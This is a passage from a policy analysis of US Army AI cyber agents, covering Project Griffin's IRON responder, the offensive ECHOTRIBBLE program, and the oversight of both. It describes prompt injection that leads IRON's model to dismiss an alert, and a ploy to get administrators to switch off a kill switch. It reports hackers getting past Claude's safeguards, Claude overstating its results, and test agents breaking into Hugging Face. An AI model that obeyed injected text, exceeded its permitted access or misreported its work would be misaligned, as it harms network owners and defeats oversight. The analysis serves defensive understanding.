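But Eubank may use "in the loop" more loosely, to mean that people supervise the agents closely. The daily check-in would then be one of the main controls, but a weak one for any agent that can make changes. An agent that began wrongly disabling accounts at 9 a.m. could lock out most of a base before the next day's meeting. Eubank's remarks describe agents that search, not agents that disable accounts, but he has not listed the agents' permissions, so the possibility can't be ruled out.

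The red team agents are harder to fit into the benign reading because they do more than observe. They test a defense by attacking it, and exploiting a flaw can crash a server or alter a file. If they operate outside the sandbox, the October statement is true only if a person approves each attack that could have such an effect.

Letting an agent read data also carries risks. To hunt well, it needs access to logs and files on many computers, so an intruder who took over its account would learn a lot about the network. It also has to read scripts and file names that intruders wrote, which exposes it to prompt injection. Intruders could hide an instruction to skip a folder or report that a computer is clean. Army officials know about this kind of trick because their April exercise covered ways to lure and manipulate an adversary's agents, according to Axios. A foreign military could try the same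 methods on the Army's agents.

### Six months of work in two days

Eubank claims that an agent can do in two days what took an analytic support officer six months. Ceder reports the claim but does not say what the work was.

The claim is plausible for some tasks. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, and an agent running nonstop for two days works 48, so it would need to do about 20 times as much per hour. Software can easily exceed that rate when the job is mostly reading logs. For some of these jobs, a conventional script would be just as quick, so the gain would come more from automation in general than from using an agent.

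Several missing facts could change the comparison between the officer's work and the agent's. The officer may have worked on the task full-time for six months or alongside other duties. The task force may have spent weeks preparing the data and correcting failed attempts before the agent's two-day run. Most important, the agent's answer may have been better or worse than the officer's.

Checking the agent's results could also use up much of the time the agent saves. If it reported 2,000 suspicious events and a person needed 15 minutes to examine each, checking would take 500 hours, or about three months for one analyst. The whole job would then shrink from six months to three, rather than to two days.

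Army Cyber Command could test the claim fairly cheaply by hiding, say, 50 known intrusions in a copy of a network and giving the same data to the agent and to several analysts who had not seen it. It could then compare how many intrusions each found, how many false alarms each raised, and how many hours people spent in total, including setup and checking. The analysts should have ordinary search software, because otherwise the test would partly measure the benefit of having any modern tool. Until the command publishes something like that, the claim is decent evidence that agents can process a lot of material quickly, but weak evidence that they find intruders as well as people do.

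### Why the task force avoided frontier models

Eubank said the command had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, the most capable ones that the large AI companies sell. He wanted to show that the work was possible without those companies, though smaller firms apparently still help. In his interview with DefenseScoop, he gave the price of tokens and a lack of AI governance as his two main reasons. Without governance, he said, "we're going to price ourselves out of business", so he seems to have been thinking about controlling spending at least as much as about safety.

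Cost is a serious problem for agents that read logs all day. If each of the 17 mission elements processed a billion tokens a day at a dollar per million, the bill would be $17,000 a day, or about $6.2 million a year, more than Cyber Command's entire AI request for 2026. The cost of a model that the Army runs on its own computers depends mainly on the hardware and does not rise with every line the agent reads. The Army would also control when the model changes and could not suddenly lose it in a dispute with a vendor.

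The choice goes against the department's general direction. Hegseth's January strategy calls for the newest commercial models within 30 days of release, and Sutton told the House it was imperative to "adopt and integrate frontier AI at speed". Axios reported in April that Anthropic was holding back its Mythos Preview model because of the model's hacking abilities, and that the National Security Agency was among the few agencies with access. A model unusually good at breaking into networks would probably also be good at recognizing how someone else had done it. By avoiding such models, Army Cyber Command may be missing intruders that the models would catch.

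How much it loses depends on the job. A small model with good training data may be enough to sort routine log entries, while reconstructing a careful attacker's intrusion across dozens of computers may need the best model available. The command could use cheap models for most of the search and send only the hardest cases to an expensive one. Cyber Command's interchangeable infrastructure should make this easier. Computing power would still be a constraint, because the Army has to find the hardware to run its own models, and Eubank expects that "we're never going to have" enough.

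## Project Griffin: automated response to network attacks

Through Project Griffin, the Army is trying to automate the response to network attacks. Task Force Lexington's agents look for intruders but apparently leave the response to people. Project Griffin's main system, the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON), would read security alerts, estimate which ones indicate real attacks, and cut off computers or block traffic without waiting for a person. Those actions would put it at level 4 or higher, so it would have operational access by design. It is still a small pilot. The Army announced two contractors in October 2026, and there seems to be no public report of IRON acting on a live network.

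### From a tabletop exercise to a contract

In September 2025, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll hosted the Army's first tabletop exercise on AI, a discussion of an imagined crisis, with about 15 chief executives. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), the exercise led to Project ARIA, which covers AI models for units in the field, agents for budget work, and supply chain management.

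The second exercise, on April 27, 2026, was about cyber defense. Executives from 14 companies, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, spent half a day at the Pentagon. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes a scenario set in 2027, in which a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has grown into a cyber war against US military networks. The adversary uses AI to launch repeated salvos of attacks, each adapted to the Army's latest defenses, faster than human defenders can keep up. The Army asked the executives for existing products that could help, and for ways to address the weaknesses caused by running old and new systems side by side.

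Each executive made suggestions and officials asked questions, but nobody simulated the attacks, so the exercise couldn't show whether an automated response would have worked. Several of the companies sell automated defenses, but Lt. Gen. Eubank said he left with 19 points to work on, none of them a product. The biggest was how much risk to accept from agents. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, asked whether the level of human involvement should depend on the situation, with agents given more autonomy in a conflict than in peacetime.

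Pugh's office then cut about 20 ideas to three, one of which is Project Griffin, according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. The second would extend Panoptic Junction, which currently flags threats, to act on them too. The third would use agents to assess the security of the Army's network and its vendors. Pugh said Griffin's agents would respond "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future even autonomously", and acknowledged that this raises policy and legal questions.

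The Army asked for proposals in August and gave companies about a week to reply. Lawrence reported that it received more than 100 and narrowed them to ten, then two. The winners were AWS and World Wide Technology (WWT), a technology services company, and the pilot has a combined value of $2.6 million (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). WWT is working with the company Crogl to connect agents to the tools and data that cyber teams already use. Task Force Secure, a unit of Army Cyber Command, will run the resulting system.

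Six months from exercise to contract is quick for the Pentagon, though the Army had talked of piloting tools within 30 to 90 days. The contract's value is small, about 2 percent of what U.S. Cyber Command requested for AI in 2027, and running costs could easily exceed it. At a dollar per million tokens, using 20,000 tokens on each of a million alerts a day would cost $7.3 million a year. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, warned companies against offering a pilot that "looks great" and then charging an inflated price. IRON will probably need to sort most alerts with conventional software and use a language model only for the difficult ones.

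The threat in the exercise was hypothetical in April, but part of it has since appeared. CISA, the US civilian cyber agency, reports in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that by November it had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents against federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. It found that the agents made intrusions faster and more numerous but used the same techniques and exploited the same weaknesses as before. Its advice is therefore mostly familiar: take systems off the public internet, install security updates promptly, and limit permissions. These measures remove openings before an attack begins, so even a good automated response would be only part of an adequate defense.

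### One alert, step by step

Suppose that at 2 a.m. a computer in an Army supply office uses a legitimate Windows tool to download a program from an unfamiliar address. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* and the Army's notice, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, describe what the Army wants IRON to do. For this computer, it would go roughly like this:

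1. **Sensor data.** Monitoring software on the computer raises an alert. IRON receives it almost immediately, along with alerts from other sensors on the network.
2. **Assessment.** IRON examines the context to separate a real threat from a false alarm. It might check whether an administrator had scheduled maintenance for that night.
3. **Threshold.** IRON compares its confidence with thresholds that administrators have set. Different thresholds allow different responses.
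4. **Command.** If its confidence is high enough, IRON sends a command to an existing security product, such as Microsoft Defender or the device-management tool Tychon. The product then cuts the computer off from the network.
5. **Record.** IRON creates a service ticket for the action, so that people can check later what it did.
6. **Reversal.** If the download turns out to be harmless, an administrator can use an "undo" function to reverse the command. A "master kill switch" would stop pending actions at the higher tiers within seconds.

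The Army currently wants commands in seven functions. DefenseScoop names two of them, temporary firewall blocks and patching (installing a fix for a software flaw). The Army's notice also gives isolating a computer as an example of a response. These actions carry very different risks, since a temporary block ends by itself, while a patch may break something that depended on the old version of the software.

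Some of this is already on the market. Defender can isolate a computer automatically, and Microsoft reports that it did so at a company, QNET, 128 seconds after the first high-severity alert. The attacker there had also used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch a malicious file. The Pentagon's IT agency launched a monitoring service based on Defender for Endpoint in early 2025, according to *DISA launches advanced endpoint detection for cyber defense in Endguard* (Probst, 2025). IRON's main addition would be to combine evidence from many products and apply one set of thresholds to all of them. IRON and Defender could conflict if an administrator undid IRON's command to isolate a computer and Defender then isolated it again.

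The audit record can also be wrong. A security product may acknowledge a command and then fail to carry it out, which would make a ticket based on the acknowledgment inaccurate. *The Speed Problem*, from the Army contractor WWT, recommends confirming the result of every autonomous action through a separate source of data. If IRON isolated the supply office's computer, for example, the computer's regular status signal should stop. The Army's notice does not mention such a check.

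### How sure IRON has to be

The Army leaves the thresholds to administrators, who could base them on a standard calculation from decision theory. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack, *F* the loss from acting on a false alarm, and *M* the extra loss from leaving a real attack alone. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and waiting has an expected loss of *p* × *M*. Acting is better when

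*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The losses below are illustrative. Only their ratio matters, so the unit could be dollars or hours of lost work.

| Action | Loss if the alarm is false (*F*) | Loss if an attack continues (*M*) | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one address at the firewall | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Isolate a server | 10 | 20 | 33% |

Blocking an address can be right even when the alert is probably false, because a wrong block inconveniences a few people for an hour, while a missed attack does 20 times as much harm. IRON should require much stronger evidence before isolating a server, because that cuts off everyone who depends on it. A single threshold for all seven functions would make IRON either too slow to block addresses or too quick to isolate servers.

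The formula assumes that the action stops the attack. If a firewall block worked only half the time, because attackers often switched to another address, the benefit of acting would halve and the threshold would rise from 4.8 to 9.1 percent. The threshold for a server would rise from 33 to 50 percent.

Administrators also have to choose the losses, which is harder than doing the arithmetic. The loss from wrongly isolating a server depends on what the server does that day. A machine that schedules fuel deliveries may matter little in an ordinary week and a great deal during a deployment, so IRON would need an up-to-date record of each machine's importance. The Army's mix of old and new systems probably makes that record hard to keep.

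### Why most alarms would be false

The threshold is useful only if IRON's estimate of *p* is accurate. As with Panoptic Junction, false alarms can easily outnumber real attacks, but a second check can help. Suppose a network records a million events, of which ten are real attacks. A first check catches 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless events. A second, independent check of all the flagged events confirms 90 percent of the real attacks and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the false alarms.

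| Stage | Real attacks | Harmless events | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first check | 9.9 | about 1,000 | about 1% |
| Confirmed by the second check | 8.9 | about 10 | about 47% |

After the first check, an alarm has only a 1 percent chance of being real, which is too low even for a firewall block. After the second check, the chance is about 47 percent, which is enough for either action. But the two checks together miss about one attack in ten.

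These numbers are also illustrative, and real ones may be worse. In 2025 Microsoft introduced Project Ire, an AI agent that takes a program apart to decide whether it is malicious. It wrongly flagged 4 percent of safe files in one test, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), which quotes the developers calling its overall performance "moderate". If the first check above had a 4 percent false alarm rate, about 40,000 harmless events would reach the second check and 400 would pass it. Only about 2 percent of confirmed alarms would then be real, too few to justify either action. Project Ire examined files instead of network events, and newer systems may do much better, so IRON's rate could differ. The Army should therefore measure false alarms on its own network before it lets IRON act.

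The second check must also be independent of the first. Suppose both checks flag a rare maintenance tool, so that the second wrongly confirms half of the first one's false alarms. Fewer than 2 percent of the confirmed alarms would then be real. Two language models given the same log entry could easily make the same mistake. A check based on different evidence, such as whether the computer has started sending out unusual amounts of data, would be safer.

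A war would change the calculation, though not quite as Pugh suggested. A missed attack does more harm in wartime, but so does wrongly isolating a server that supports combat units. If both harms double, the threshold for acting stays the same. The stronger reason to act more readily is that attacks become more common. With 1,000 real attacks in the million events instead of ten, about half of the alarms from the first check alone would be real, and IRON could act on them without lowering its threshold.

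The example also helps show when the Army needs autonomy. After both checks, about 19 alarms remain. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes under 40 minutes, so one analyst could approve every action. On a network with a billion events and the same rates, about 19,000 alarms would remain. Reviewing them would take over 600 hours, or a day's work for about 80 analysts. People could still approve the riskiest actions, such as isolating important servers, and leave temporary blocks to IRON.

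Delay is a problem even when analysts have few alarms to review, because they may be asleep or busy when one comes in. Defender needed only about two minutes in the QNET case. The argument for letting software act is therefore strongest for quick actions that cause little disruption, used against attacks that spread within minutes. It is much weaker for patching, which can usually wait for a person unless attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

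### Prompt injection

Those error rates assume that the attacker isn't trying to influence the assessment. But IRON has to read material that attackers can write, including file names, web addresses, email subjects and the commands they run on a compromised computer. If a language model makes the assessment, any of that material can contain a prompt injection.

Suppose the intruder in the supply office adds a comment to the download command, claiming that the download is part of an approved security test and telling the reader to close the alert. The computer ignores comments, so the command works as usual. The monitoring software copies the whole command into its alert, and IRON's orchestration layer puts the alert into the model's input along with the Army's instructions. The model may then rate the download as harmless, even though the intruder never had access to IRON.

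Conventional software can avoid the equivalent problem. A well-built database program, for example, sends its commands and a user's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. Training it to give less weight to instructions inside data helps, but nothing in the model's design guarantees that it will. An attacker can also keep trying. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, 300 attempts give about a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

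Repeated attempts risk exposing the attacker. Ordinary commands rarely contain requests to close an alert, so a simple filter could treat such text as a sign of an attack. But skilled attackers would avoid obvious wording, for instance by choosing a file name that looks like it belongs to the Army's own test software.

An attacker could also exploit IRON by making an important server look infected so that the Army disconnects it. Automated response carries this risk even without language models. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes research in which the SANS Institute, a security training organization, warned that under certain conditions an attacker could use Defender's automatic response to disable all of an organization's user accounts. The damage could be wider with IRON, which would be able to send commands to several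 such products.

In June 2026, Microsoft described a case in which an attacker hid a comment in a problem report for a software project. The project handled such reports with an automated process that had very broad permissions. Microsoft calls the technique script injection, so a language model may not have been the weak point. Still, the case shows how dangerous it is to feed text from strangers to a process that can make changes.

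The Army can limit the damage by splitting the work between two programs. The first reads the raw alert and can output only fixed fields, such as the computer's identification number, the type of activity and a score. The second receives only those fields and chooses the response, so the attacker's text never reaches it. The attacker could still distort the score, but could not make the second program follow a new instruction. Conventional software could also stop IRON from isolating listed servers without approval and cap the number of computers it can cut off in an hour, even if the model were completely fooled.

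Prompt injection also weakens the second check in the earlier example. If the attacker's text reaches both checks, one well-written comment may fool both. The 47 percent figure would then no longer apply, and the share of missed attacks could be far above one in ten. At least one check should use evidence that the attacker can't easily insert text into, such as traffic volumes or login times.

Army officials seem well aware that IRON could become a target. Sok said that if adversaries attack the Army's agents, "now we're exposed", and called an OpenAI model's intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face a "reality check". In April, Eubank told reporters that the Army was at a "very nascent stage" in learning to defend its own AI, according to Axios. Four months later, the Army asked companies for an agent that could disconnect Army computers. It told them the agent must not create new weaknesses,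 but the contractors still have to find a way to meet that goal.

### What undo cannot restore

The undo function can reverse IRON's commands, for example by reconnecting a computer or removing a firewall block, but it can't reverse the disruption those commands have already caused. If IRON isolates the fuel-scheduling server for four hours, an administrator may be able to reconnect it in seconds, but the trucks that left without orders will still be in the wrong place, and people may have to re-enter four hours of requests by hand.

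Patching is harder to reverse. Installing a patch may restart the computer, erasing unsaved work and traces in memory that could have helped investigators identify an intruder. Some updates also convert stored data to a new format that the old version can't read, so removing the patch doesn't restore the old system. The Army could require a tested backup before IRON installs anything, though this would slow the response somewhat. AWS should be familiar with such problems because its Kiro agent reportedly caused an outage.

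Undo also can't help when IRON wrongly does nothing. If a hidden comment causes it to ignore an intruder, there is no command to reverse, and undo can't reverse the theft of any files. Even a correct action can have lasting effects, because isolating a computer alerts the intruder that the Army has noticed. Investigators sometimes prefer to watch an intruder quietly until they have found every computer the intruder controls.

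Undo is still valuable, especially if people use it quickly, because the harm from a false alarm depends largely on how long the mistake lasts. Suppose the loss of 10 for a wrongly isolated server represents an eight-hour outage. If someone reviews every isolation and reverses mistakes within 48 minutes, the loss falls to about 1, and the threshold drops from 33 to 4.8 percent. A well-staffed review desk would let the Army use IRON more aggressively. If the Army used IRON to reduce its night staff, mistakes would last longer and the thresholds would have to rise.

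The kill switch has a narrower use because it stops only pending actions. A firewall block can take effect in a fraction of a second, before anyone could reach the switch. The switch helps only if IRON waits between choosing an action and carrying it out, and someone is watching during that time. A 30-second delay before isolating a server might be reasonable, but it would also give a real attacker 30 more seconds to act.

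An adversary might provoke a series of false isolations to convince administrators that IRON had malfunctioned, then begin the real attack once they had used the switch to turn it off.

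## ECHOTRIBBLE: planned agents for attacking networks

IRON would act on the Army's own computers, but Army Cyber Command wants other agents to act on an adversary's. Its program ECHOTRIBBLE calls for software that moves through a foreign network by itself, finds a target and "neutralizes" it with little human oversight. In October 2026 the program's managers picked one company's proposal, but there is no public sign that anyone has built the software. If the software worked as planned, it would make several decisions that people now make during an attack, sometimes while nobody could communicate with it.

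### What the Army has asked for

The command's technology center runs the program with the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), a defense nonprofit. Much of the program is public, and CFIC has posted an event summary and slides online. *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries* (Pearl, 2026) reports that CFIC also calls the program by a plainer name, the "Agentic C2 Framework Tool". C2 stands for command and control, which in hacking usually means the software an operator uses to direct computers after breaking into them.

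*US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes CFIC's requirement that the tool work with "minimal human oversight", including on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to other networks. In one example from the slides, the software starts on a laptop and copies itself to other devices on the same network.

The public papers refer to "threats/targets", which could also describe a tool for clearing intruders off the Army's own network. The clearest evidence of an offensive purpose is in documents that Biddle obtained for The Intercept, in which the Army told vendors, in answer to their questions, that the program is "primarily focused" on offensive missions. Neutralizing a threat could mean disabling it temporarily, disabling it completely or deleting it. For a server that schedules trains, the result could range from an hour's delay to the loss of all its records. It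 is not clear whether a person or the agent would choose among these effects.

It is also unclear how much the Army would decide in advance. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a summary of Biddle's article, mentions "predefined triggers" that would determine what and where the agents attack, but also a requirement for "Self-Directed Behavior". The event summary refers to agents "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets", which could mean that a person names the target beforehand or that the agent has to find it from a description. This is probably the most important open question about the program, because an agent allowed to disable one particular server has a much narrower job than one allowed to disable whatever supports a missile unit.

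### One bid and no known prototype

CFIC held an event for interested vendors in Augusta, Georgia, on June 24. It drew 43 people from 29 organizations, including Amazon Web Services and an Air Force cyber squadron. Companies later submitted 65 white papers, and five presented their ideas at a virtual event from October 6 to 8. The program's managers picked one. According to Stanciuc, CFIC has not named the company and says a statement of work and a contract will follow. The contract's value is not public.

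The June slides list delivery of a prototype for around November 23, about six months after the start of work. Work would have had to begin in late May to meet that date, before the vendors had met. If the six months run from a contract signed after the October selection, the prototype is due in mid-April 2027 at the earliest. There seems to be no public report of delivery yet.

Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions, including one about how it would keep the software from causing accidental damage, and does not seem to have replied publicly since.

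The Army may already use AI in attacks in other ways. The commander of the 780th Military Intelligence Brigade, which carries out cyber operations, wrote in the brigade's magazine, The BYTE, in early 2026 that AI "is being deployed now" and that its uses include "even offensive cyber". But the commander was describing government and defense as a whole, and "offensive cyber" could mean software that helps people write code, so this is weak evidence that anyone in the US military is using attack agents.

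### How the United States approves offensive cyber operations

The full approval rules are secret, but laws and officials' statements give an outline. Under an Obama-era directive, any cyber operation likely to have significant consequences needed the president's approval. In 2018 Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which lets the president delegate authority over defined kinds of operations to the secretary of defense, so the Pentagon doesn't need White House approval for each one. Later administrations may have changed the process.

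Congress also made such operations easier in 2018 by classing clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activity, which exempts them from the presidential finding that covert action requires. But the Pentagon must notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 48 hours of a "sensitive" operation. Whether an operation is sensitive depends partly on the planners' own estimates of side effects, detection and retaliation.

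A presidential memorandum of August 12, 2026 addresses a different matter, helping federal law enforcement act against foreign criminal groups, according to Reuters' *Trump signed memo to allow use of cyber tools* (2026). The memorandum also creates a hacking program for private companies, according to Chertoff's *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (2026).

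Suppose Cyber Command wants to shut down a foreign air-defense unit's main server for six hours during an air raid. Planners would normally write a concept of operations that names the server, the intended effect and the likely side effects. Lawyers would review it, and intelligence agencies could object if the attack would deprive them of a source of information. Once an authorized official had approved the plan, operators would break in, perhaps months before the raid, and wait for the order to act.

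The official in this example approves a fairly specific plan, but an ECHOTRIBBLE agent would work out much of the plan after the approval. The official could still set the goal, the permitted effects and an end date. But the estimate of side effects would have to cover every route the agent might take, and planners may not know all of those routes. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons would not require an extra review, because it exempts cyber tools.

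### Decisions the agent would make

The table compares an operation run by people with one run by an agent that has no contact with its operators. The right-hand column is an inference from the program's stated aims.

| Decision | Operation run by people | Agent out of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Operators choose each machine to enter and can ask for advice about an unexpected one | The agent chooses |
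| Target | Analysts identify it beforehand and operators confirm it on arrival | The agent compares what it finds with a name or description |
| Timing | A commander gives the order, often to fit another operation | The agent acts when preset conditions are met |
| Stopping | A commander calls off the attack | The agent stops when it finishes or reaches a preset limit |

Militaries have probably handed such decisions to software before. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control network had no internet connection. It spread to tens of thousands of computers elsewhere but did little harm there, because it attacked only when it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. It was also programmed to stop spreading after a set date.

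Stuxnet's programmers had made all those decisions in advance, and another expert could have checked their rules line by line before release. This approach works when planners know exactly what the target looks like. A language-model agent would be more useful when they don't, since it could interpret an unfamiliar network as it went. But nobody could check its decisions before release, because it would make them during the operation.

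### Wrong targets and damage on the way

Hyrum Anderson, who heads the AI security company Abundant, worries less about whether an agent would hit its target than about how it would get there. He asked Biddle whether an agent might pass through an American water utility that the adversary was using as a base, "and take that down too".

The scenario is realistic because foreign hackers work through other people's computers. The Chinese group Volt Typhoon used hundreds of privately owned routers in the United States, and the FBI got a court's permission before removing the malware, an operation it announced in January 2024. A human team on an American machine could stop and ask who had authority over it. An agent would first have to realize where it was, which the machine's address and files might not make clear.

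Small risks also add up as the software spreads. Suppose that at each machine, an agent has a 1 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it may alter something there. The chance of at least one such mistake would be 18 percent if it moved through 20 machines, and 87 percent if it copied itself to 200. Many of those mistakes would be harmless, but one on a hospital's server might cause harm.

Self-copying software has caused this kind of severe damage even without AI. The 2017 NotPetya attack, which the US government blames on Russia's military, started in Ukraine and spread to shipping, drug and food companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

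An adversary could also cause mistakes on purpose. It could label a civilian server as a missile-control system, or put a note on a real missile-control system to make it look like it belongs to a clinic.

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralize threats is "incredibly dangerous". Krueger founded a group that wants a moratorium on AI development, so his view is unsurprising, but the main evidence for it is sound. Commercial agents have already broken into systems that nobody had told them to attack.

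Bot Mutiny reports a narrower argument from William Marcellino, a behavioral scientist at the research organization RAND, that current AI lacks the deep knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognize a bad idea. This probably underestimates the best models, which could often tell from a few file names that a server belongs to a hospital. But those models run in data centers, which an agent on an air-gapped network could not reach.

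The agents would have to carry their models with them. At half a byte per parameter (one of the numbers that make up a model), a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes, which is a lot to move around a network unnoticed. One with a trillion parameters would take up 500 gigabytes and could not run on an ordinary laptop. So the agents would probably have to use small, weaker models, or fixed rules, in the places where no person could help them.

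### Stopping an agent that rarely reports

According to the Tom's Hardware article *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*, the agents would report as little as possible and destroy themselves when finished. Both features would help keep an operation secret, since every message gives the defenders something to notice. But people can correct or recall an agent only while it is in contact with them.

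The table shows the effect of different schedules over a 30-day mission, assuming each contact carries a 2 percent chance that the defenders detect the agent.

| Contact | Chance of detection over the mission | Longest wait for an order to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 45% | 1 day |
| Weekly | 8% | 7 days |
| None | 0% from messages | Until the agent stops by itself |

If the two countries agreed to a ceasefire on the third day, an agent with weekly contact could still attack four days later. An expiry date would help, but a date early enough to be safe might come before the agent had reached its target. The Army could also let the agent move and observe without contact but require a signal from a person before it damages anything. People would then still choose the target and the timing, two of the most important decisions, but the agent could not attack anywhere a signal can't reach it.

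These problems would be new for Army Cyber Command. In August, Lt. Gen. Eubank told DefenseScoop that the command's leaders meet every day to decide which risks should be a human's responsibility and which can be an agent's. Daily meetings are a reasonable way to supervise agents on the Army's own network, but they can do little to supervise an agent that might not report for a week.

### The case for building it

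Speed is one of the main arguments for using these agents. According to Axios, Cyber Command's first AI officer had the job of bringing AI into offensive as well as defensive operations, partly to make them faster. Speed matters less when operators break in long before they need to act, as they do in many operations, and more when the other side automates its defense. Defender took about two minutes in the QNET case, and a person working over a slow connection would struggle to respond in that time. An agent already inside the network might manage it. Even then, the Army could let the agent choose its path quickly and still have a person approve the final attack.

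The argument from lost communication is stronger. In a war, an adversary may jam or cut communication links, and some military systems have no outside connection at all. Remote operators can't work in either case, so the alternatives to an agent are fixed software like Stuxnet, a physical attack or no attack. Disabling a radar for an hour with software could kill fewer people than bombing it. That advantage depends on the software staying on the radar's network, and without communication nobody can tell whether it has spread.

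Supporters can also point to adversaries' use of AI. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports that an Iran-linked group used Claude to try to target US naval forces. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which Claude did most of the work of attacking about 30 organizations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first documented autonomous cyber attack and notes that it succeeded against several networks despite flaws in Claude's reasoning.

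Neither case shows that the United States needs an agent that attacks without approval. According to Anthropic, the people behind the 2025 campaign still made a few key decisions, such as when to move from studying a network to breaking in and which data to take. Foreign attack agents are also a stronger reason to speed up defense than to build an attack agent, because disabling a foreign server does not fix vulnerable servers at home.

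### What remains unsolved

Dotterrer and colleagues work at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point but write in their own names. They expect agents to become part of daily offensive and defensive cyber operations, and want the military to adopt them. They worry about a "control deficit", a growing gap between what agents can do and people's ability to direct them responsibly. They drew their list of problems from three months of weekly discussions and a review of existing research, so it reflects expert judgment rather than new experiments.

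Automated hacking has advanced quickly. In 2016, programs in a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could find, fix and exploit software flaws by themselves, but only in formats the organizers had defined. By 2024, agents built on GPT-4 could exploit 87 percent of a set of known flaws when given a description of each. They did poorly without descriptions, but teams of specialized agents have since done better. The newest models can attack networks of several machines without special supporting software.

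Dotterrer and colleagues still judge that agents fall short of what real operations demand. CISA found that attackers used agents in numerous incidents in 2026, but those attackers can often tolerate failure. A criminal group that attacks 30 companies and gets into three may be satisfied. The Army would need to reach one particular system, avoid affecting neighboring ones and know whether the attack had worked. Agents could get better at breaking in without gaining any of those abilities.

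Three other problems on the list concern control more directly. Agents add weaknesses that an adversary can exploit. Operators cannot easily see why an agent made a choice, so they may not trust it enough to use it, or may trust it without question. Law and policy do not yet settle how to govern autonomous operations or limit the risk of escalation.

These problems make one another worse. A commander might, for instance, allow an agent to attack only if it identifies targets correctly 99 percent of the time. To measure that, testers would need a realistic copy of the adversary's network, but often the reason to send an agent instead of a fixed program is that nobody knows what the network looks like. A good score on a practice network would be weak evidence of how the agent would perform on the real one, especially if the defenders had set out to mislead it.

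Fail-safes have the same weakness. An expiry date works only if the agent's clock is right, and a rule against touching hospitals works only if the agent recognizes one. The Army could enforce both in conventional software, but that software would still run on the adversary's computer, where the defenders could change the clock, copy the agent before it deleted itself, or take it apart to learn how it works.

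## Break-ins by AI agents on civilian networks

Incidents on civilian networks already show what AI agents do with hacking tools and an internet connection, though ECHOTRIBBLE itself may not exist yet. In the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic detected, hackers deliberately directed its model Claude at their targets. In 2026, agents broke into real organizations' systems, or tried to, while AI companies and a British government institute were testing them. The testers never intended this. The military can probably learn more from these accidents than from the espionage campaign, because the agents exceeded their limits on networks that security professionals were supposed to be watching.

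### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days tracing it and banning the accounts involved. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), calls the Chinese group behind the campaign GTG-1002. The roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The hackers got past Claude's safety training by posing as a security firm testing defenses. According to Piscitello's *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign*, they assigned copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to every phase from scouting a network to stealing its data.

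Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but share of work is a poor measure of control. People picked the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack. They decided when to break in and what to take, and they approved the use of stolen passwords to get deeper into a network. If an attack had 1,000 steps and people handled five of them, they would have done 0.5 percent of the work but made most of the decisions that a military approval process is meant to cover. On the five-level scale, Claude was at level 3 for those decisions and at level 4 or 5 for the rest.

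The campaign may not have worked well. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins and found that Claude often overstated its results, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The hackers therefore had to check its claims.

Outside researchers also questioned how autonomous the attack was. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same intruders. Without those traces, outsiders cannot check the 80 to 90 percent figure. But it became much harder in July 2026 to doubt that agents could do most of an attack at all.

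### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

That month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran in a sandbox with no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal service.

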